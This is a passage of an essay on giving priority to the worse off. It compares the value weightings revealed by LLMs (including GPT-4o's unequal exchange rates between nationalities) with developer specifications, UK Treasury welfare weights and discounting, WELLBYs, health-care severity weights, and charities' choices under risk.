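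### Group weights and priority

If GPT-4o does count a Pakistani life for more than an American one, a weight attached to nationality is still different from priority to the worse off, even though Pakistan is much poorer. It would favour a rich banker in Karachi over a homeless man in Chicago, which a prioritarian weight would not. Priority also wouldn't explain the tenfold exchange rate between Japanese and American lives, because Japanese people are not nearly badly off enough compared with Americans.

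The logarithm in the fitted curve is concave, but it doesn't give priority to the worse off either, because it flattens as the number of lives saved grows, not as each person's well-being rises. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If all these people are equally well off and gain equally, a prioritarian, like a utilitarian, values the second increase 1,000 times as much as the first.

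*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models set different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, and takes no position on whether they should. An extra dollar does less for a richer person, so a model could pay richer travellers more even if it gives everyone's well-being equal weight. To test whether a model gives priority to the worse off, researchers would have to keep the group and the size of the benefit fixed and vary only how well off the recipient is.

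*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found gender asymmetries in models' moral judgements, with several models disadvantaging men. Weighting people by gender is not giving priority to the worse off either.

### From posed tasks to decisions at scale

Tests like these are much better at ruling out particular rules than at establishing which rule a model follows. GPT-4o's preference for (35, 35) shows that it was not applying a prioritarian sum to that menu. But many rules fit a few dozen answers, and the model may apply none of them on other tasks.

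The evidence on whether stated preferences carry over to other behaviour is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the quality of models' outputs in 8,400 pairs, where one output in each pair was linked to an outcome with a higher fitted utility for the model. It reported no overall effect on quality. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context.

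A system acting at scale may also never have to make the comparison that researchers ask about. Suppose a model advises 1,000 clinics separately and always gives a clinic's spare appointment to its sickest patient. Each decision favours the worse off, but the sickest patient at one clinic may be healthier than everybody at another, and the model never compares them. Its overall effect depends on how many appointments each clinic had to begin with, which no test of its answers would reveal.

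### What developers ask for

Developers could state the rule they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, though it acknowledges that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, describes guidance on being helpful to three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. It also mentions heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. A patient whose place in a queue depends on Claude's advice may not be a principal, and such heuristics do not specify how much her gain counts against a larger gain for someone healthier.

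OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Uphold fairness" among its rules. Other rules protect potentially vulnerable people by prohibiting encouragement of self-harm and hateful content about protected groups, and by supporting users in mental health discussions. These rules govern how a model treats a person or a group, and their headings give no weights for choosing between two people who both need help. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also connects fairness with openness, because people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does before they can challenge it. Both a utilitarian system and a leximin system could be open in this way.

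Anthropic's heuristics, as the summary describes them, do not amount to an aggregation rule, and neither does a heading such as "Uphold fairness". When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest option, two models usually chose equality, while Gemini most often chose the highest total. Han and colleagues recommend that designers ask a model to report the criterion it applied along with its recommendation. For a system that allocates something scarce, it would help more to report how much larger the better-off person's gain would have to be to change the recommendation.

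## How governments, health systems and charities weight the worse off

British officials already use an exchange rate between gains to richer and poorer people, though only for money. It appears in HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the guidance that UK departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. Analysts adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, then multiply a group's change in income by a welfare weight:

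(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The table compares this exponent with two others that British officials use or have been advised to use.

| Group's income, relative to the national median | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.25 | Exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.46 |
| Four-fifths | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

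The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. At 1.3, an extra £1,000 for a household on half the median income counts as £2,460. The Treasury justifies this extra weight by the diminishing value of money, not by priority to the worse off. Everyone's well-being counts equally, so γ for well-being is zero.

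The formula works best for small changes in income. If a programme doubles the income of a household on half the median, the formula gives every pound a weight of 2.46, although the weight should fall towards 1 as the household approaches the median. Adjusting the weight as income rises gives an average of about 1.54, so the formula overstates the benefit by about 60%.

The exponent is also a poor guide to what the government funds. Applying the weights is optional, and analysts who do so must also show the unweighted figures. Ministers then weigh distribution against risk, public cost and unpriced benefits. The calculation covers only UK residents, so it leaves out the world's poorest people.

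### One curve for people and another for time

The Treasury also applies the diminishing value of money when it compares the present with the future, because an extra pound will do less for future people if they are richer. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year and uses an exponent of 1.0. Consumption then doubles in about 35 years, which by itself halves the value of an extra pound. A group that already has twice the median income gets a weight of 0.41 rather than 0.5, so the Treasury weights the same income gap differently depending on whether the richer people live now or later.

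The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommends 1.25 for both purposes. It also finds that departments use welfare weights inconsistently and recommends applying them routinely. The government has since lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026).

According to the Treasury, the welfare weights apply to money. With an exponent of 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much if it goes to a person with half another's income. Freeman and Groom call the exponent "inequality aversion" and write that the 2.4 applies to the poorer person's well-being. If it did, analysts would still have to allow for the greater value of money to a poorer person. Assuming well-being rises with the logarithm of income, this would double the weight, so an extra pound for the poorer person would count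 4.8 times as much.

The distinction matters for health benefits, which analysts discount at only 1.5% a year under the February 2026 guidance because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. A health benefit 30 years away keeps 64% of its value, against 36% for other benefits at the old rate of 3.5%. Freeman and Groom would instead give health a monetary value that rises with incomes, then discount it like everything else. If that value rises by 2% a year, the result is almost the same.

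But if analysts value a year of healthy life at one national figure and then apply the income weights to it, a healthy year for someone on half the median income would count 2.4 times as much as one for someone on the median. A correction meant for money would then give priority to poorer people's well-being itself. That may be a good policy, but the diminishing value of money cannot justify it.

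### A point of life satisfaction

HM Treasury allows analysts to measure benefits that don't show up in income using the WELLBY, or well-being year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Analysts estimate a programme's effect from statistical relationships between life satisfaction and circumstances such as having a job, rather than by asking people how much the programme changed their lives.

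Measuring life satisfaction can reveal disadvantages that income weights miss. Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people in work, even after researchers allow for their lower income, so two households on the same income can differ a good deal in well-being.

The WELLBY is linear. Raising one person from 2 to 3 counts as much as raising another from 8 to 9, or ten people by a tenth of a point each. Ranking programmes by WELLBYs means setting γ = 0 on the life satisfaction scale. Cooper and colleagues apply a concave curve to the same kind of data to calculate "representative life satisfaction".

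The Treasury's two methods therefore treat the worse off differently. An analyst gives extra weight to a programme that raises poor people's incomes if she values the money, but not if she measures the resulting life satisfaction. The methods are consistent as long as the income weight correctly reflects how much more satisfaction a pound brings a poorer person. An analyst who also applied the income weight to measured life satisfaction would count the diminishing value of money twice.

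### What changes when economists use a social welfare function

Adler and Norheim write that prioritarianism has not yet influenced government practice as other economic tools have. Their volume applies it to taxation, health, risk regulation, education, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. Tax theory has had a prioritarian option since 1971, when the economist James Mirrlees analysed income tax using the Kolm-Pollak form, with the utilitarian sum as a special case. In his model, the government chooses tax rates to maximise the total, knowing that people will change how much they work in response. But most later studies have used the utilitarian version.

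When assessing safety regulation, economists often value a small reduction in people's risk of dying by what they would pay for it. If a richer woman would pay £400 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000 and a poorer woman would pay £100, the same protection counts four times as much for the richer one. Using a single average price for everyone removes that bias, but still gives no extra weight to people whose lives are going badly. Adler and Norheim report studies finding that this method's rankings differ from those of both utilitarian and prioritarian social welfare functions.

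The choice between a utilitarian and a prioritarian function is therefore only one of the choices that matter. A government that switched from willingness to pay to an unweighted sum of well-being would rank some safety measures differently, even without giving priority to the worse off.

### Severity and distribution in health care

Health economists usually compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. Adding up QALYs applies the plain sum to health.

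Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which the health economist Richard Cookson and colleagues have developed, adds information about who gains. It has two parts, which an invented example can illustrate. Two programmes cost the same:

| | Healthy years for the poorest fifth | Healthy years for the richest fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Programme Y | 500 | 300 | 800 |

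An equity impact analysis presents the table and leaves the judgement to the decision-maker. An equity trade-off analysis also sets a weight for the poorest fifth's gains. Here Y is better if that weight is above 2. At the health levels in Robson and colleagues' survey (62 and 74 healthy years), a weight of 2 corresponds to a γ of about 3.9. X is therefore better at Costa-Font and Cowell's estimate of 0.8 for health, and Y is better at Robson and colleagues' 10.95. Because the published estimates differ so much, the break-even weight is probably more useful to a health minister than a ranking at any one value of γ.

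According to Adler and Norheim, most such analyses have set the weights directly or based them on people's rank. Rank weights raise the problem of Rick, because a patient's priority can change when people the programme does not affect become healthier or sicker. Some researchers recommend the γ family or the Kolm-Pollak form instead.

A full analysis takes time and data that health systems often lack. A shorter method compares only the health of a programme's recipients with that of the rest of the population. Officials have used it in low-income countries, and in Norway and the Netherlands when deciding whether to pay for new treatments. It can show that a new drug would go to people in very poor health, but not who loses when the health service cuts something else to pay for the drug, and those people may be just as ill.

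The literature also defines severity in more than one way. Suppose a 70-year-old who has always been healthy will die this year without treatment, while a 20-year-old has a condition that will leave him with only 40 more healthy years. The older patient has priority if severity means little remaining health, but the younger one has priority if it means little health over a whole life, because he will have 60 healthy years in total and the older patient has already had 70. The same curve can therefore give opposite priorities depending on which definition it is applied to.

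Neither definition covers how well a person's life is going apart from their health, so a rich man with a severe illness gets priority over a homeless man with a milder one. Health systems have a practical reason for this, because their budgets and responsibilities are for health. But a severity weight is then evidence only that a health system gives priority to sicker people, who are often, but not always, worse off.

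In 2014 a World Health Organization advisory group partly addressed the gap, after more than 70 low- and middle-income countries had asked for help with extending health coverage to everyone. Cost-effectiveness had been the organisation's key criterion for setting priorities. The group recommended adding priority to the worse off and protection against financial risk, because medical bills can make a family poor. A country that adopts all three criteria still has to decide how many healthy years it would give up to meet the two new ones.

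### The same grant under three measures

Charities face the same choice, and one that bids for British government funding may have to follow the Green Book. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has long treated each doubling of a person's income as an equal benefit, which means valuing income by a logarithmic function, or an exponent of 1.0. It has used separate "moral weights" to compare such a gain with averting a death. Because those weights compare kinds of benefit, they do not by themselves give priority to people who are worse off.

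To see what each measure does, suppose a charity has £100,000 and three ways to spend it. The effects last a year, and none of the programmes saves lives or affects how many people are born, so the problems of population size do not arise.

| Programme | People helped | Annual income | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 100 | from £1,000 to £2,000 | from 4 to 4.5 |
| Therapy for depression | 100 | from £20,000 to £22,000 | from 6 to 6.8 |
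| Relief of severe chronic pain | 20 | from £8,000 to £8,800 | from 1 to 3 |

The next table shows the programmes' scores, with therapy set to 100 in each row. The concave sums use life satisfaction as the measure of well-being.

| Measure | Cash | Therapy | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income gained | 50 | 100 | 8 |
| Logarithm of income | 727 | 100 | 20 |
| Total life satisfaction | 63 | 100 | 50 |
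| Concave sum, γ = 0.5 | 77 | 100 | 93 |
| Concave sum, γ = 1 | 94 | 100 | 176 |
| Concave sum, γ = 2 | 142 | 100 | 680 |

Cash ranks far ahead by the logarithm of income because its recipients are very poor, but that measure ignores nearly everything that therapy and pain relief do. Therapy ranks first by total life satisfaction, producing 80 WELLBYs against 50 for cash and 40 for pain relief. Pain relief ranks first by a concave sum if γ is above about 0.56. Therapy would still be just ahead at 0.48, which is Layard and Oparina's estimate of the median γ among the British public.

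The people with the lowest incomes are not the people with the lowest life satisfaction. A charity could therefore give cash, sincerely describe this as helping the worst off, and still miss the people who rate their own lives lowest. A mildly concave curve would not favour cash, which overtakes therapy only when γ is above about 1.15 and still ranks below pain relief at that point.

The result for pain relief depends heavily on the starting level, which is close to zero. If these patients were really at 2 and rose to 4, the total gain would still be 40 WELLBYs, but their logarithmic score would fall from 176 to 111. A charity that uses a concave sum therefore needs good data on how badly off people were before it helped them.

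### The case for a plain sum in charitable work

One argument for the plain sum is that it is easier to use. It requires only the size of each change, while a concave sum also requires people's starting levels, a zero point and a value for γ. Adler and Norheim answer that a prioritarian sum keeps most of utilitarianism's convenience, including separability. They are right about the calculation, but collecting the extra data is a burden for a small charity, and an error in a starting level can change its decision.

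A stronger argument is that the diminishing value of money already favours the poor. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra pound does 20 times as much good for someone on £1,000 a year as for someone on £20,000. If the poorer person's life satisfaction is 4 and the other's is 6, a prioritarian with γ = 1 multiplies that ratio by 1.5. Most of the case for sending money to very poor people therefore doesn't depend on giving priority to the worse off, and donors who agree on it can postpone the dispute about priority.

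A charity that chooses pain relief over therapy also forgoes a larger total benefit to other people, giving up 80 points of life satisfaction to produce 40. The people who miss out on therapy are depressed, and some of them may find it hard to accept that their larger total gain counts for less. Prioritarians can fairly answer that comparing the points this way already counts everyone's gains equally.

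The argument about money also fails where priority matters most. It works for cash because helping poor people costs little. In the invented example, helping one person in severe pain costs £5,000 and helping one person with depression costs £1,000, so the unweighted sum of well-being ranks treating depression first, even though the people with depression are better off. The table gives the highest price per patient at which pain relief would still rank first.

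| Rule | Highest price per patient |
|---|---|
| Plain sum of life satisfaction | £2,500 |
| γ = 0.5 | £4,600 |
| γ = 1 | £8,800 |
| γ = 2 | £24,000 |
| Leximin | no limit |

I think a charity would do better to publish a price like this than a value of γ. Donors can judge whether £8,800 is too much to spend on one patient, but few have a view about exponents. The charity should also show them what the same curve implies in other cases, since a curve steep enough for the hardest cases can lead to the extreme refusals in the calibration dilemmas.

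### When the donor is the cautious one

Donors often say that they prefer proven charities to risky ones. A donor can have this preference without concern for the worse off, and vice versa, though the two can be confused because both put weight on bad outcomes. HM Treasury also treats the distribution of benefits and the risk appetite of decision-makers as separate considerations.

Suppose a treatment programme would certainly raise 100 people from 2 to 4. A research project has a 1% chance of doing the same for 20,000 people and otherwise achieves nothing, so on average it helps 200. Everyone starts at the same level and would gain the same amount, so a concave curve gives each person's gain the same weight. A prioritarian who follows the ex post rule therefore values the research twice as much as the treatment, whatever her γ.

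Someone who follows the ex ante rule prefers the gamble even more strongly. If all 20,000 people have the same small chance of benefiting, each person's expected level rises from 2 to 2.02. Under the logarithm, these small improvements are together worth almost three times as much as the large improvements for 100 people. Priority to the worse off can therefore favour the gamble.

A cautious donor who follows Buchak's theory of risk can reach the opposite conclusion. In the version that squares probabilities, a 1% chance of helping 20,000 people is worth as much as helping two people for certain. This donor would much rather fund the treatment programme, even if she cares no more about the worse off than a utilitarian does.

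A donor might be cautious about the difference her own gift makes or about how the world turns out, and the two kinds of caution can lead to opposite choices. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that would lower a country's well-being from 100 to 20. A preparedness programme would keep it from falling below 30 but do nothing if no pandemic came. An ordinary programme would add 0.9 in either case.

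| How the donor values each programme | Preparedness | Ordinary programme |
|---|---|---|
| By the average gain | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| With caution about the difference her gift makes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| With caution about how the world turns out | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Both cautious rows use Buchak's squared probabilities. The donor in the middle row dislikes the 90% chance that her gift will achieve nothing, while the donor in the bottom row dislikes the possibility of a terrible year and values whatever makes it less terrible. If a whole field of philanthropy consists of such gambles, its rank among causes can depend on which kind of caution the donor has.

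Freeman and Groom side with the second kind for public spending. They recommend a discount rate of 1.5% for programmes whose benefits come when society is in severe decline, such as pandemic preparedness, and 3% for ordinary ones. A benefit expected in 30 years would keep 64% of its value at 1.5%, compared with 41% at 3%. They recommend the lower rate because an extra pound is worth more when people are poor. This reasoning applies the money curve to possible futures.

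Caution about whether one's own gift makes a difference is harder to defend in altruistic work, because a patient does not benefit from the donor's confidence that her gift helped. Suppose 100 donors each choose between the treatment programme and a separate research project like the one above. If they all choose treatment, they help 10,000 people for certain. If they all choose research, they help 20,000 people on average, but there is a 37% chance that every project fails and they help nobody.
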